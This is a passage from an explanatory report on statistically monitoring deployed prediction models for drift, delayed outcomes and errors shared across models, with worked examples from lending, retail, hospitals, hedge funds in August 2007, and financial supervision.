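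The method needs at least 59 successful runs to set a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% with 95% confidence. With exactly 59, the threshold is the highest value the monitor reached in any of them. A company could apply the same idea to 59 stable weeks of forecasts, restarting the monitor each week, but the 5% limit would then apply to each week separately. Using quarters would require almost 15 years of stable data. The runs must also be independent, and consecutive weeks may not be.

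### Running many monitors at once

Running more monitors also produces more false alarms. If 20 independent monitors each have a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. A retailer that runs a standard cumulative-sum chart for each of 1,000 stores, and adds one error measurement to each chart per day, will get about two false alarms a day. Timans and colleagues note that their method's guarantee covers each monitor over time but not all the monitors together.

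The simplest correction is to divide the 5% false-alarm probability by the number of monitors. With 20 monitors, each is allowed 0.25%, so its threshold rises from 20 to 400. With half-stake bets, an alarm then takes 15 positive errors in a row instead of 8.

Kuang and Xia combine monitors by averaging their stakes, with weights chosen in advance, and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20. An average of fair stakes is also fair, so the overall chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%. The monitors can depend on each other, as long as each bet is fair given everything any of the monitors has already seen.

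If only one of 20 equally weighted monitors detects a change, its stake must reach about 400 to raise an alarm, as with the simple correction. If five stakes grow together, each needs to reach only 80, which takes 11 positive errors in a row instead of 15. This makes averaging particularly useful for errors that many models or stores share. After an alarm, the monitors with the largest stakes are the first ones to check.

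Kuang and Xia average two monitors, one for changes in the typical value and one for changes in spread. When errors grow in both directions, their average rank stays the same, and the method of Shaer and colleagues almost never detected such changes in the tests. The combined monitor detected them, and was nearly as fast as the specialised monitor at detecting one-sided changes.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

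The software company SAS lists three ways to design a cumulative-sum chart: by average run length, by the probability of error, or by cost. A cost-based design needs estimates of how often changes happen and how much each false alarm and each day of delay costs.

Suppose a company monitors one forecast error a day, and a shift of one standard deviation happens about once every 1,000 days. Investigating a false alarm costs $2,000. The expected cost over those 1,000 days is

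$2,000 × 1,000 / (average run length) + (daily cost of delay) × (detection delay)

The table gives this cost for a chart with k = 0.5, using Siegmund's approximation for the two highest thresholds.

| Alarm threshold | Average days between false alarms | Average detection delay, days | Cost if delay costs $500 a day | Cost if delay costs $5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 6.4 | $37,100 | $65,900 |
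| 4 | 168 | 8.4 | $16,100 | $53,900 |
| 5 | 465 | 10.4 | $9,500 | $56,300 |
| 6 | 1,300 | 12.4 | $7,700 | $63,500 |
| 8 | 9,500 | 16.4 | $8,400 | $82,200 |

Raising the threshold by 1 nearly triples the time between false alarms but adds only about two days of delay. The best threshold in the table is 6 if delay costs $500 a day and 4 if it costs $5,000. A company that doesn't know which figure is right could use the standard threshold of 5, which costs about 23% more than the best choice at $500 a day and 4% more at $5,000. It would lose far more by choosing 3 at $500 a day or 8 at $5,000.

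The cost of delay should include every commitment the company makes before it can stop. At Zillow's pace of about 105 home purchases a day and its later average loss of $24,738 per home, one day of delay would have cost about $2.6 million. Investigating a false alarm every week could be worthwhile if the more sensitive threshold let the company detect a real change even one day sooner.

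## Monitoring when outcomes arrive late or never

An organisation can't calculate a model's error until it learns the outcome. For consumer loans this takes 12 to 36 months, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). In other cases the organisation never learns the outcome, or its own decision changes it. Each of these problems biases a monitor differently.

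### How missing outcomes bias a monitor

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans with a predicted default rate of 10%, so it expects 100 defaults. Normally a fifth of all defaults happen in the first six months. Then the economy worsens, and 200 of these borrowers will eventually default, 40 of them within six months. If the lender checks at six months and counts all the other loans as repaid, its ratio of observed to expected defaults is 40/100, or 0.4. The predicted rate then looks far too high, although it is half the true rate. If the lender counts only loans that have already ended, it overestimates the default rate, because almost all of those loans are defaults.

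A better comparison is with earlier loans at the same age, which had 20 defaults per 1,000 after six months. This gives the correct ratio of 2.0. The method works as long as defaults take about the same time to happen as they used to. In *Drift or Immaturity?* (2026), models trained on mortgage records that counted defaults still to come as repayments underestimated default rates for the six most recent years of loans, with a median error of 59% to 66%. Correcting for the age of the loans helped, but trying to learn how quickly each recent group defaults rarely helped.

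Delay alone is less harmful than bias. If every outcome arrives after exactly 30 days, the monitor is a month late but unbiased. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that bias appears when whether an organisation observes an outcome depends on the model's decision or on the outcome itself.

Rejected loan applicants are an example of the first kind. Suppose a model predicts a 5% default rate for 800 applicants and 40% for another 200, and the lender rejects the 200. If 40 of the 800 default, the ratio of actual to predicted defaults is 1. But if only 15% of the rejected applicants would now default, the total for all 1,000 would be 70 defaults, compared with 120 predicted, a ratio of 0.58. The lender is turning away good customers, but its monitor covers only approved loans and shows no error. Unlike Zillow, which could look up what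 its declined homes later sold for, the lender can't check these predictions later because it never made the loans.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that testing a credit model only on accepted applicants overestimates its performance. A lender can give more weight to the accepted applicants who most resemble the rejected ones, but this corrects the bias only if the recorded data explain who got a loan. For example, the correction fails if staff reject people because of a court judgment that isn't among the model's inputs.

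When a hospital acts on a prediction, it can change the outcome. Suppose 100 patients each have a 30% predicted risk of an unplanned return to hospital, and follow-up appointments halve that risk. Only 15 return, so the ratio of actual to predicted returns is 0.5, even though the predictions were right about the risk without follow-up. If that underlying risk then doubles to 60% and the model still predicts 30%, 30 patients return and the ratio is 1.0. The model therefore appears accurate when it is underestimating the underlying risk by half.

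*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) simulates this problem for a model that predicts such returns. In some scenarios, a monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest of the methods compared, and in others it was one of the slowest.

One remedy is to monitor only untreated patients, comparing outcomes over time among those with the same predicted risk. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, proved that this can work if treatment decisions depend only on the prediction and other recorded information, or if any bias from unrecorded information stays constant. In one of their simulations, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. Detection took much longer when risk had risen most among those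 patients, because few of them were untreated.

### Substitutes for outcomes

An organisation that can't wait for outcomes can monitor something else, but each substitute depends on an assumption.

| Substitute | What the organisation compares | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift | Current inputs with past inputs | Accuracy changes when the inputs do |
| Model confidence | The model's current probabilities with its past ones | The probabilities are still right |
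| Early proxy | Missed first payments with those of earlier borrowers | The proxy still predicts the final outcome equally well |
| Random sample | The model's answers with those of human reviewers | Reviewers can find the right answer |
| Disagreement | The answers of several models | When one model is wrong, another is usually right |

Financial firms most often monitor inputs with the population stability index, and usually treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). For each category or range of an input, the analyst multiplies the change in its share of cases by the logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, and then adds up the results. If existing customers go from 50% of a lender's applicants to 72%, the index is

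0.22 × ln(0.72/0.50) − 0.22 × ln(0.28/0.50) ≈ 0.21

This is enough to trigger an alarm, but it does no harm if the model is equally accurate for existing and new customers. A large change in an input is also harmless if the model barely uses that input. Some alarms occur by chance, because organisations often test many inputs at once. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation with 22 inputs in which occasional alerts appeared before anything had changed and were unrelated to the size of later changes. The share of the model's positive predictions that were right fell from 78% to below 70%, but none of the input monitors gave a reliable signal.

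A regime change can leave a model's inputs unchanged. If employers start laying people off, loan applicants may have the same incomes and debts as before but default twice as often. A monitor that uses only inputs and predictions then receives the same kind of data as before, so it raises alarms no more often. A better statistical test can't fix this, because those data contain no information about the change.

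A model's confidence can also become misleading after conditions change. If a model gives its answers an average probability of 90%, an analyst can estimate that 90% of them are right. After a regime change, the model may give the same probabilities but be right much less often. Early proxies, such as missed first payments, contain new information about outcomes, but their relationship to those outcomes can change too. For example, if a lender lets borrowers skip their first payment, fewer will be recorded as missing it, although they are no more likely to repay the loan.

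### D3M: disagreement within one model

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), which is designed to raise an alarm only when a change in the inputs makes the model less accurate. D3M relies on the fact that many slightly different models fit the training data about equally well. If these models also agree on new cases, the training data probably still determine the answer, but if they disagree, the deployed model's answers may be guesses.

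Training many models takes a lot of computation, so D3M trains one neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case. The organisation uses the average as its prediction, and random draws from the range give alternative predictions.

Before deployment, D3M takes many batches of familiar cases that the model didn't see in training. For each batch, it draws many sets of alternative predictions, measures how often each set disagrees with the deployed model's predictions, and records the highest disagreement rate. After deployment, it does the same for each new batch, without needing outcomes. For example, if 90% of the familiar batches had a highest rate below 14%, a new batch with a highest rate of 20% would raise an alarm.

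Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three public datasets with shifts known to reduce accuracy. The datasets contain heart-disease records from different hospitals, a new set of photographs collected in much the same way as the original set, and tissue slides from different hospitals. The table gives the share of batches that raised an alarm when the false-alarm rate was at most 10%. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and retrains models during monitoring.

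| Dataset | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 20 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 25% | 69% | 82% |
| Photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% |
| Tissue slides | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% |

Results on the heart-disease data varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50. The 10% limit on false alarms applies to each batch, so an organisation that checks one batch a day should expect a false alarm about every ten days unless it uses one of the methods for continuous monitoring.

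The researchers also used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on pre-2018 data lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few false alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added patients of other ages, its performance clearly fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives.

These are good results for unfamiliar inputs. However, the mathematical guarantees assume that the correct answer for any given input is the same before and after deployment, so they don't cover a regime change. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a situation in which this assumption holds and the model gets worse, but the highest disagreement rate doesn't rise. The detection rate then falls to about the false-alarm rate, however many cases the monitor has. They suggest that a more accurate original model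 makes this less likely.

### Prediction-powered monitoring: a few true outcomes

If people can check a few cases, another model can label many more, and the organisation can use the checked cases to correct the model's labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the deployed model's error rate in this way:

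estimated error rate = (error rate according to the labelling model, on unchecked cases) + (true error rate − error rate according to the labelling model, both on checked cases)

Suppose the labelling model's answers imply an error rate of 12% for the deployed model on 1,500 unchecked cases. On 100 cases checked by people, its answers imply an error rate of 13%, but the actual rate is 20%. The labelling model understated the error rate by 7 percentage points on the checked cases, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 7% = 19%.

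If the checked cases are a random sample, this estimate is right on average even when the labelling model is poor. A better labelling model makes the estimate more precise, so real changes show up sooner. The method also weights the labelling model according to how well its past labels matched the true outcomes.

The method uses Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule, so the limit is the error rate before deployment plus a tolerance. In the experiments, each step provided one true outcome and 15 unchecked cases, and Zhang and colleagues allowed a fairly high 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

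The first experiment gradually added noise to photographs. The deployed model's average error crossed the limit at about step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true outcomes raised one at about step 800. A monitor without any true outcomes never raised an alarm. In the second experiment, a small language model started to receive questions that were too hard for it, and its error crossed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only true outcomes raised one at about step 530. The choice of labelling model made a larger difference than this, with average alarm times ranging from step 509 for the weakest model to step 450 for GPT-4.1.

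With one checked case per step, the method therefore saved people from checking about 30 to 40 cases before each alarm. This is useful when checking takes a lot of time or money, but the method still needs true outcomes promptly. A lender that has to wait two years to learn which loans default can't use it to monitor this month's loans.

### Counterfactual model testing: reproducing the change

If no recent outcomes are available, an organisation can try to recreate current conditions with old cases whose outcomes it knows. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that this requires knowing why the inputs changed. Their main example is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave, or a fault in the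 data pipeline may have replaced some people's listening totals with zeros even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

A common way to estimate a model's performance without recent outcomes is to give more weight to old cases that resemble the current ones. When listening had actually fallen, this method estimated the model's F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, with an average error of 0.01. When a pipeline fault caused the same kind of shift, the average error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that performance hadn't changed.

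Counterfactual model testing handles the two causes separately. If the pipeline now fails to find a profile for 30% of customers, the analyst removes the profile from a random 30% of the old cases and fills the gap with the same default value the pipeline uses. The analyst then reweights the old cases to match the current population, using only inputs that the fault didn't affect. For example, if a group has grown from 40% to 60% of customers, each of its old cases counts 1.5 times. The analyst then runs the model on the altered cases and compares its predictions with the known outcomes. To estimate how much repairing one of the faults would help, the analyst repeats the test without that fault.

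Leest and colleagues tested the method on 12 benchmark datasets and on data about subscriptions, trip times and loan defaults. The population changes were real, but the pipeline faults were simulated. On the subscription data with missing values, estimated accuracy was off by an average of 13.5 percentage points when the analyst assumed no change, 4.9 with ordinary reweighting, and 3.0 when the analyst reproduced both the population change and the fault. The method usually did best on the other datasets too, though not on every measure. The main experiments assumed that the organisation had identified every fault.

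In a 12-week illustration, the subscription model's outcomes arrived after 37 days. In week 6, the profile lookup failed for many customers. This changed the inputs greatly but was mostly harmless, since repairing the lookup would have gained little. In week 8, the model's performance dropped sharply and the method missed it. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled in a week, for unknown reasons. Reweighting old cases can't detect such a change if the same kinds of customers have become more likely to leave, because the old outcomes still reflect how likely those customers were to leave before.

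### When the models agree on the wrong answer

Disagreement between separate models has another limitation, which matters most for correlated errors. Suppose two fraud models each misclassify 10% of transactions, and their errors are unrelated. Each transaction is either fraudulent or not, so the models disagree whenever exactly one is wrong. The table shows what happens if both error rates triple.

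| | Before the change | After, unrelated errors | After, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's error rate | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Both models wrong | 1% | 9% | 22% |
| Models disagree | 18% | 42% | 16% |

If the errors stay unrelated, disagreement more than doubles and the monitor raises an alarm. If their correlation rises to about 0.6, disagreement falls slightly, even though each model is wrong three times as often as before. An analyst who assumed unrelated errors would conclude from the 16% disagreement that each model was wrong on only about 9% of transactions. Treating a fall in disagreement as an alarm wouldn't help much, because disagreement also falls when both models improve.

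Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate what share of the more accurate model's errors a second model reveals by disagreeing. It is

1 − (joint failure rate) / (error rate of the more accurate model)

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are unrelated, the joint failure rate is 0.5%, so the weaker model reveals 90% of the better model's errors. If the weaker model makes every error the better model makes, the joint failure rate is 5% and the weaker model reveals none of those errors.

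Fifteen language models then judged whether statements were true. Of the statements that two models both accepted, up to 37% were false. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But pairs accepted the same false statement almost as often across families (8.9%) as within them (9.8%), and with a second method the rate was higher across families. Models can also share errors on questions with more than two possible answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

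Some shared errors can be detected without outcomes. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, they must share an error, because the statements can't both be true. But if both models accept only the false statement, this check misses the error. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on known shared errors. It ranked a shared error above a correctly accepted statement 82% of the time on familiar data but only 64% to 66% on new datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a detector may therefore work least well after conditions change.

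D3M has a related weakness because its alternative predictions all come from one network with the same training data and inputs. If the alternatives are all wrong in the same way, they don't disagree. D3M's good results on unfamiliar inputs suggest that covariate shift doesn't usually produce such shared errors. But if a regime change leaves the inputs unchanged, the alternatives agree exactly as often as before.

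Shared errors do less damage to prediction-powered monitoring. If the labelling model gives the same wrong answers as the deployed one, the error rate measured against its labels is zero, and the whole estimate comes from the correction based on the checked cases. In the earlier example, the estimate would be 0% + (20% − 0%) = 20%. The organisation loses the extra precision but still has a valid random sample.

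### The price of a random audit

A random audit, in which people check a sample of the model's decisions, can detect shared errors and regime changes directly. To detect a rise in the error rate from p₀ to p₁, the number of cases needed is roughly

n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where z₁ is 2.33 for a 1% chance of a false alarm and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the change. For a rise from 10% to 20%, n is (2.33 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4)²/0.1², or about 107. The figures in the table are slightly higher because errors come in whole numbers.

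| Error rate rises from 10% to | Cases to check | Time at five minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 | 3 hours |
| 20% | 120 | 10 hours |
| 15% | 420 | 35 hours |
| 12% | 2,400 | 200 hours |

The number of cases an audit needs hardly depends on how many decisions the model makes, so an audit costs a company with a million decisions a week about the same as one with 10,000. Detecting a small change takes many more cases than detecting a large one. With weekly audits, a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm about every two years.

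A company with two models can reduce the cost of auditing by checking only the cases on which they agree, provided that people already review the disagreements. In the fraud example, both models are normally wrong on about 1.2% of these cases. After the correlated change, they are wrong on 26%. Suppose the company checks 11 such cases at random and raises an alarm if at least two are wrong. This gives a 0.8% chance of a false alarm and an 83% chance of detecting the change. The audit would need more cases if the models already shared many errors before the change. The company also needs a larger sample from a stable period to measure the normal error rate.

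A lender can audit predictions for rejected loan applicants by approving a few of them at random. Kozodoi and colleagues used data from a lender that had done this and found that tests on previously accepted applicants alone gave misleading results. In the earlier example, the model predicted a 40% default rate for rejected applicants when the true rate was 15%. The lender could approve 25 of them and conclude that the prediction is too high if five or fewer default. This test would have a 3% chance of a false alarm and an 84% chance of detecting the error. If each default costs $3,000 and the prediction is right, the expected loss from defaults is $30,000, less the interest from borrowers who repay.

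A lender that approves a few applicants at random still has to wait for their loans to mature, so it needs to do this every month. An audit gives a quick answer only when people can determine the truth now, as they often can for a suspected fraud or a misread document. When treatment changes the outcome, hospitals can similarly withhold the model's advice for some randomly chosen patients, but only when it is ethical.

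## Monitoring several models as one group

Most of the monitors described so far track one model at a time. An organisation with many models often gives each its own dashboard and limits, so a small error shared by all the models can stay within every limit.

Suppose a retailer has 20 regional demand models, and the daily errors of each have a standard deviation of 10 crates. One day, every model starts predicting 5 crates more than before, or half a standard deviation, so the retailer orders 100 extra crates a day. If each dashboard raises an alarm at 3 standard deviations, each model's daily chance of an alarm rises only from 0.27% to 0.64%. Across all 20, alarms come about every 8 days instead of every 19, which is easy to mistake for chance.

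### Averaging the errors and counting their signs

To make such a shift easier to detect, the analyst can standardise each model's signed error for the day, as for a cumulative-sum chart, and average the results over all 20 models.

The standard deviation of this group average is √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/20), where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. If ρ is 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.31, so the shift of 0.5 is 1.6 standard deviations. If ρ is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.72, and the same shift is only 0.7 standard deviations.

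Another signal is the share of models that err in the same direction. If 20 models err independently and are equally likely to be too high or too low, 16 or more will err in the same direction on about 1.2% of days. Correlation makes this more common even when nothing has changed, because one shared shock, such as an unexpectedly warm weekend, pushes most of the models the same way. If the correlation between the models' errors is 0.5, 16 or more err in the same direction on almost half of all days, and all 20 do on about one day in ten.

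The table assumes normally distributed errors, the same correlation between every pair of models, and no dependence between days. The delays are for a standard cumulative-sum chart (k = 0.5, threshold = 5) of the group average.

| Error correlation | Shift, in standard deviations of the group average | Average detection delay, days | 16 or more of 20 on one side, normally | The same after the shift |
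|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 3 | 1.2% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 5 | 5% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 20 | 48% | 57% |

A chart for a single model would take 38 days on average to detect the change. With 20 separate charts, the first alarm would come sooner, but the charts would also produce a false alarm about every 23 days if the models' errors were independent.

At a correlation of 0.5, adding models hardly improves detection, but collecting more days of data does, provided that the shared shocks differ from day to day. The shift of 0.7 standard deviations becomes 2.8 when averaged over 16 days.

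Correlation varies between pairs of real models, so it is safer to calculate the group average for each day of the stable period and measure its standard deviation directly. The normal range for the count should come from the same days. Using the 1.2% figure for models with a correlation of 0.5 would cause a false alarm every other day.

The two signals work best together. If a broken input raises one model's error to 12 standard deviations, the group average rises by 0.6, which is more than the shared shift in the example, but the count changes by at most one. A high average with an ordinary count therefore suggests that a few models have failed badly, while a rise in both suggests a shared cause.

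A shared cause may also affect only part of the group. Suppose five of the 20 models use the same supplier's data, and a fault raises their errors by one standard deviation. If the correlation between models is 0.05, the average of all 20 rises by 0.8 of its own standard deviation, while the average of those five rises by 2.0 of its own. Separate averages for each supplier, data feed and base model are therefore worth calculating. An average weighted by the money at stake is also useful, because the largest models may shift while many small ones don't. If outcomes arrive late, the analyst can calculate the same signals from decision data, such as each model's approval rate.

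### Why rolling correlation is a poor alarm

A third signal is the rolling correlation between the models' errors, which the analyst recalculates daily over a recent window, such as the last 60 days. It can show that the models have started to respond to the same shocks, even if their average error is still zero. If so, the group's limits need to be wider.

Estimating the correlation between models' errors takes a lot of data. If two models' errors have a true correlation of 0.1, an estimate from 60 days of data will usually fall between about −0.16 and 0.35. Averaging the estimates for all 190 pairs of 20 models narrows this range, but less than averaging 190 independent estimates would, because the pairs share models and days.

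The signal also lags. If the correlation jumps from 0.1 to 0.6 and nothing else changes, the 60-day figure will be only about 0.27 after 20 days, which is still within the normal range for a single pair. A shorter window would respond faster but be noisier.

A single extreme period can distort a rolling correlation for as long as it stays in the window. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, calculated 36-month rolling correlations among 13 indexes of hedge-fund returns. They showed the results with and without August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt, because that month strongly influenced them. They also point out that correlation can rise because individual returns have become less volatile, in which case the risk of a combined portfolio may have fallen. The analyst should therefore report covariances as well.

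Finally, rolling correlation misses a constant shared bias, because the calculation subtracts each model's average error. In the retailer's case, the correlation would rise from 0.05 to about 0.11 when half the window came from after the shift. It would then fall back to 0.05, although every model would still be predicting 5 crates too many.

### August 2007: losses across separate funds

The retailer can calculate these signals because it owns all 20 models. When the models belong to different firms, each firm has only its own results. Many hedge funds were in this position in August 2007.

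The funds used computer models to choose which shares to buy and which to sell short (borrow and sell, hoping to buy them back for less). The two sides were about equal in value, so the funds were supposed to make money whether the stock market rose or fell. In the second week of August, many of them lost heavily at the same time. Press reports put their losses for the month so far at 5% to 30%. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

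The funds' records were secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple, similar strategy. Every day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. The table gives the simulated returns for a fund with $8 of positions, half bought and half sold short, for every dollar of its own capital. The explanations are Khandani and Lo's hypotheses, partly from their second paper with the same title (2008).

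| Day | Simulated return | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +2.0% | At least one large fund sells heavily in the morning |
| Tuesday 7 August | −4.6% | The selling continues |
| Wednesday 8 August | −11.3% | Other funds cut their positions, and some short-term traders stop absorbing the sales |
| Thursday 9 August | −11.4% | More funds cut their positions |
| Friday 10 August | +23.7% | The selling ends, and new buyers may have arrived |

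The overall stock market rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general fall in share prices can't explain the first losses. Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund or bank trading desk sold its portfolio quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. This pushed down the prices of the shares it had owned and pushed up the prices of those it had sold short. Other funds with similar positions lost money, so they sold too, which caused further losses.

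The funds had similar positions partly because they had searched the same historical data for patterns, and many used the same commercial risk software. They had probably also borrowed more as competition reduced their profits. The simulated strategy's average daily return, before borrowing and trading costs, fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007. A fund would have needed almost $9 of positions per dollar of capital in 2007 to earn what $2 of positions per dollar had earned in 1998.

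Khandani and Lo stress that this account is indirect. They wrote in their first paper that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but in the second they withdrew this and said that even those directly involved may not have understood the wider situation.

Some signs of it were public. In the last full week of July, average daily trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange reached a record 2.9 billion shares, then rose to 3.6 billion in the week of the losses. Khandani and Lo also ranked shares on five measures that such funds commonly used, including book value relative to market price, and calculated how much of the variation in trading activity between shares these rankings explained. The figure never passed 5% in the first half of 2007, but rose in late July and exceeded 10% in early August. This suggests that somebody was already selling portfolios built on those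 measures.

The right five measures are much easier to choose in hindsight. Goldman Sachs's asset management business, which ran some of the affected funds, concluded that there had been no obvious early warning. Still, the calculation provides a signal about the whole group without confidential data, and a supervisor could run it every day.

### How trading feedback differs from shared prediction error

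In August 2007, the funds' own sales helped cause the price movements that produced their losses, as happened in the simulated markets of AI traders. A fund could have valued its shares correctly and still have lost a quarter of its capital in three days. By contrast, when Instacart's model overestimated what was on the shelves in 2020, other companies' predictions had not emptied them.

The rebound on Friday is the best evidence that the models had not simply stopped working. If the relationships the models relied on had broken down permanently, prices would probably not have recovered so quickly. By the following Monday evening, five simulated portfolios based on the common measures were all within 2% of their values on Wednesday morning.

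The two problems call for opposite reactions. A retailer whose models all overpredict should cut its orders, and that won't make anything worse. In the simulation, a fund that kept its positions all week lost 1.7%. On the same daily figures, a fund that halved its positions on Thursday evening would have lost about 14%, and one that sold everything then, about 25%. But a fund couldn't know on Thursday that prices would rebound, and lenders could force it to sell.

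Shared errors and feedback can also occur together. If many funds overvalue the same shares, they will all buy them, and they will all want to sell at once when they discover the error. Prices are then likely to reverse only partially.

### What financial supervisors collect

A supervisor can ask for information that firms won't give each other. Khandani and Lo wrote in 2007 that no regulator had the authority to collect the data needed to measure the risks hedge funds posed to the whole system. They also thought the funds were unlikely to restrain themselves, because if all of them agreed to borrow less, each could profit by breaking the agreement.

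The most detailed account of the data supervisors collect on AI is *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. The report describes a survey with 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on the use of AI, but few collected any on whether AI makes firms' market behaviour more alike. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often.

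The FSB found that direct measures, such as stress-test results or measures of how AI models interact, were not available. As substitutes, it proposed that supervisors could count how many institutions use each popular model or dataset, find out how far AI systems act without human approval, and test whether prices move together more in markets where firms use more AI. It also cited research linking ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and price volatility, but it found little evidence so far that AI-driven correlations affect markets.

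These counts would show where firms could fail together, but not whether they are doing so now. Most of the simulated losses in August 2007 came within three days, so an annual survey would be far too slow. The counts may also misstate the risk, because firms may use the same model for unrelated tasks or make the same errors with different models.

The FSB's latest work mainly concerns individual institutions. In June 2026 it proposed 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI, which cover governance within a firm and the stages of developing and using a system (Regulation Tomorrow, *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI*, 2026). The practices are meant to encourage firms and supervisors to share information, but they are not an international standard, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, asked the FSB to keep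 them from becoming prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). The FSB published the final report, also with 12 practices, in October (Lai, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, 2026).

In the UK, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed a wide range of financial firms about their use of AI. According to the FSB, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said in 2025 that monitoring would have to be flexible and forward-looking. Parliament's Treasury Committee has gone further and called for AI stress tests.

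Stress-testing each firm separately could miss the main danger. Ten banks might each be able to sell $2 billion of bonds safely even if the market could not absorb $20 billion in one day. A supervisor would need to give all the banks the same scenario, including the same faulty data or model update, and add up what they would buy and sell. It could then recalculate prices and ask the banks what they would do next.

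*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyses many AI agents built on one model, which share a risk that adding more agents doesn't reduce. It concludes that firms must limit their shared dependence in advance, because monitoring can't remove this risk. The paper's numbers are only illustrative, and its argument is strongest for actions that nobody can intercept or reverse, such as a completed payment to a criminal. But early detection can limit the many harmful decisions that build up over days or weeks, as Zillow's house purchases did.

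### Pooling data without causing a rush

The earlier calculation gives an idea of how much sooner pooled data could reveal a shift. Suppose 20 lenders' errors have a correlation of 0.05 and all shift by half a standard deviation. A supervisor charting their average would detect the shift after about five reports, compared with 38 for a lender charting only its own errors. The supervisor would therefore need about five weeks if lenders reported weekly, or about five years if they reported annually.

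Confidentiality is an obstacle. Sharing even one standardised error a week could reveal that a fund is in trouble, and competitors could trade against it. AI suppliers are secretive too. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that no one in the chain from developer to user fully understands how the system works, and that those who know about its risks often keep that knowledge to themselves, probably for commercial reasons.

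Firms can give a supervisor their total without revealing their individual figures. Suppose three firms have standardised errors of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one firm adds to its figure and the other subtracts. The firms might then report 5.6, 2.4 and −6.5. Each report reveals almost nothing on its own, but together they add up to 1.5, so the supervisor knows the average error is 0.5. The same method can count how many firms' errors are positive. However, the supervisor can't tell which firms are affected or check for false reports. Separate totals for the users of each major model would help find the cause, but only if each group is large enough to hide its members' figures.

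An alarm that reaches every firm at once can cause the rush it was meant to prevent. If 20 funds each hold $1 billion of the same shares and respond to an alarm by selling a quarter of them, they put $5 billion of shares on the market at the same time. Selling might be sensible for a fund if it were the only one doing so.

This danger exists only where firms' reactions affect one another's outcomes. Hospitals can safely share a warning that a sepsis model has started to issue too many alerts, because one hospital's review doesn't make another's patients sicker. But if lenders all respond to a shared warning by tightening their criteria in the same week, some sound borrowers will be unable to refinance and will default.

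In markets, it is therefore safer for the supervisor to receive daily signals privately and publish only information that changes slowly, such as how many firms depend on each model. Firms could use that information to reduce their shared dependence in calm periods, when gradual changes are less likely to move prices. But private signals are useful only if the supervisor has the staff to interpret them within days and the authority to act. The supervisor also has to avoid giving all the firms the same urgent advice.

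## Responding to an alarm

When a monitor raises an alarm, nobody knows whether anything has changed or why. Finding out can take days, and the organisation keeps making decisions in the meantime. The safest order is therefore to limit exposure first, then confirm the signal, find the cause, correct it, and restore normal operation in stages. The organisation should decide beforehand who may limit exposure, because waiting for a meeting prolongs any losses.

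### What a week's pause costs

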